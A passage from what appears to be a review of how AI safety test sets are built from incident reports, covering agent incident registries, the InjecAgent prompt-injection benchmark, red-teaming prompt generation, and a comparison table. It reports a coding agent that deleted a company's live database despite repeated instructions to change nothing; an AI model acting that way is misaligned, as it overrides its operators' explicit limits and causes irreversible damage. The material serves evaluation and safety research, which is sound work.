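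The researchers also wrote a corrected version of each conversation and ran both versions through ten moderation systems. This shows whether a system flags the bad reply and whether it leaves the good one alone. They report a significant gap between what the systems caught and what would have prevented the incidents.

The sample has strong biases. Damage to the company's reputation was the main harm in almost 90% of cases, which Le Jeune and colleagues attribute partly to their reliance on public reports, since embarrassing chatbot failures attract coverage. They looked only at harm to the company running the system, so a user's private loss may not count. Requiring a published conversation excludes most cases in which the victim kept quiet. With 68 conversations in ten categories, some categories must have very few examples.

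*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents and uses them to check a benchmark called InjecAgent. InjecAgent's 1,054 test cases involve only three of the registry's twelve attack surfaces (the parts of a system where something can go wrong), and an attacker triggers every case. The registry includes 92 safety failures with no attacker. In one case, a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions not to change anything.

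A registry of this kind can reveal gaps in a benchmark but not how common the missing failures are. Of the 487 records, 285 came from researchers' demonstrations or from people who reported a flaw to the company responsible, and only five of those involved real harm. The registry's contents therefore depend heavily on what security researchers choose to investigate. Among the records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved real harm, but the share rises to 40% when the ten most frequent sources are excluded, so Kumar and colleagues warn against reading the share as a failure rate.

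Bug reports have a different bias. According to *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), Hasan and Biswas searched 16,586 GitHub issues about AI coding tools and found 547 safety failures of 33 types. These come from programmers who noticed a problem and reported it, so they provide little evidence about agents that handle medical records or bank accounts. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* itself turns public incidents into repeatable, controlled experiments. It rebuilds an incident with and without a suspected cause to see whether that cause contributed to the harm.

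Some teams add incident reports to a top-down process. *SSP-Bench* (2026) gives a language model both older red-teaming prompts and incident reports, and asks for new prompts about "the same or related harms". The new prompts can have the same skew as the older ones, so any correction has to come from the incidents. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, combines incidents with expert guidance, which is sensible because children may be unable to report what happened to them.

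*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) starts with real cases of harms such as addiction, psychosis and suicide, writes test scenarios from them, and then clusters the scenarios to look for groups that the original categories missed. The clustering uses k-means, which tends to absorb small groups into larger ones. The paper therefore runs k-means again inside each cluster, where a rare kind of case may separate from the rest.

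### How the approaches compare

The table compares these combinations with the simpler approaches. Its entries are judgements, because none of these studies tried all four approaches on the same models with the same budget. Comparability between models depends mainly on whether they all face the same test cases. Conversations differ from model to model because they change with the chatbot's replies, and a test set aimed at one system's mistakes may be unfairly hard on that system.

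| Approach | Cost | Control of distribution | Discovery of new harms | Realism | Comparability between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free human writing | High | Low | Some, within the writers' knowledge | Human wording, but an artificial task | Good only for saved prompts |
| Free model generation | Low | Low, and worse when training rewards success | Some surprises, mostly on familiar subjects | Mixed | Poor if the attacker adapts to each model |
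| Taxonomy-first generation | Low, or moderate with expert review | High for listed harms | Very little outside the list | Often stilted | Good for a fixed set |
| Combinations | Moderate to high | High for listed harms | Best with real posts or incidents, but biased by the source | Best when built from real cases | Good until the taxonomy or targets change |
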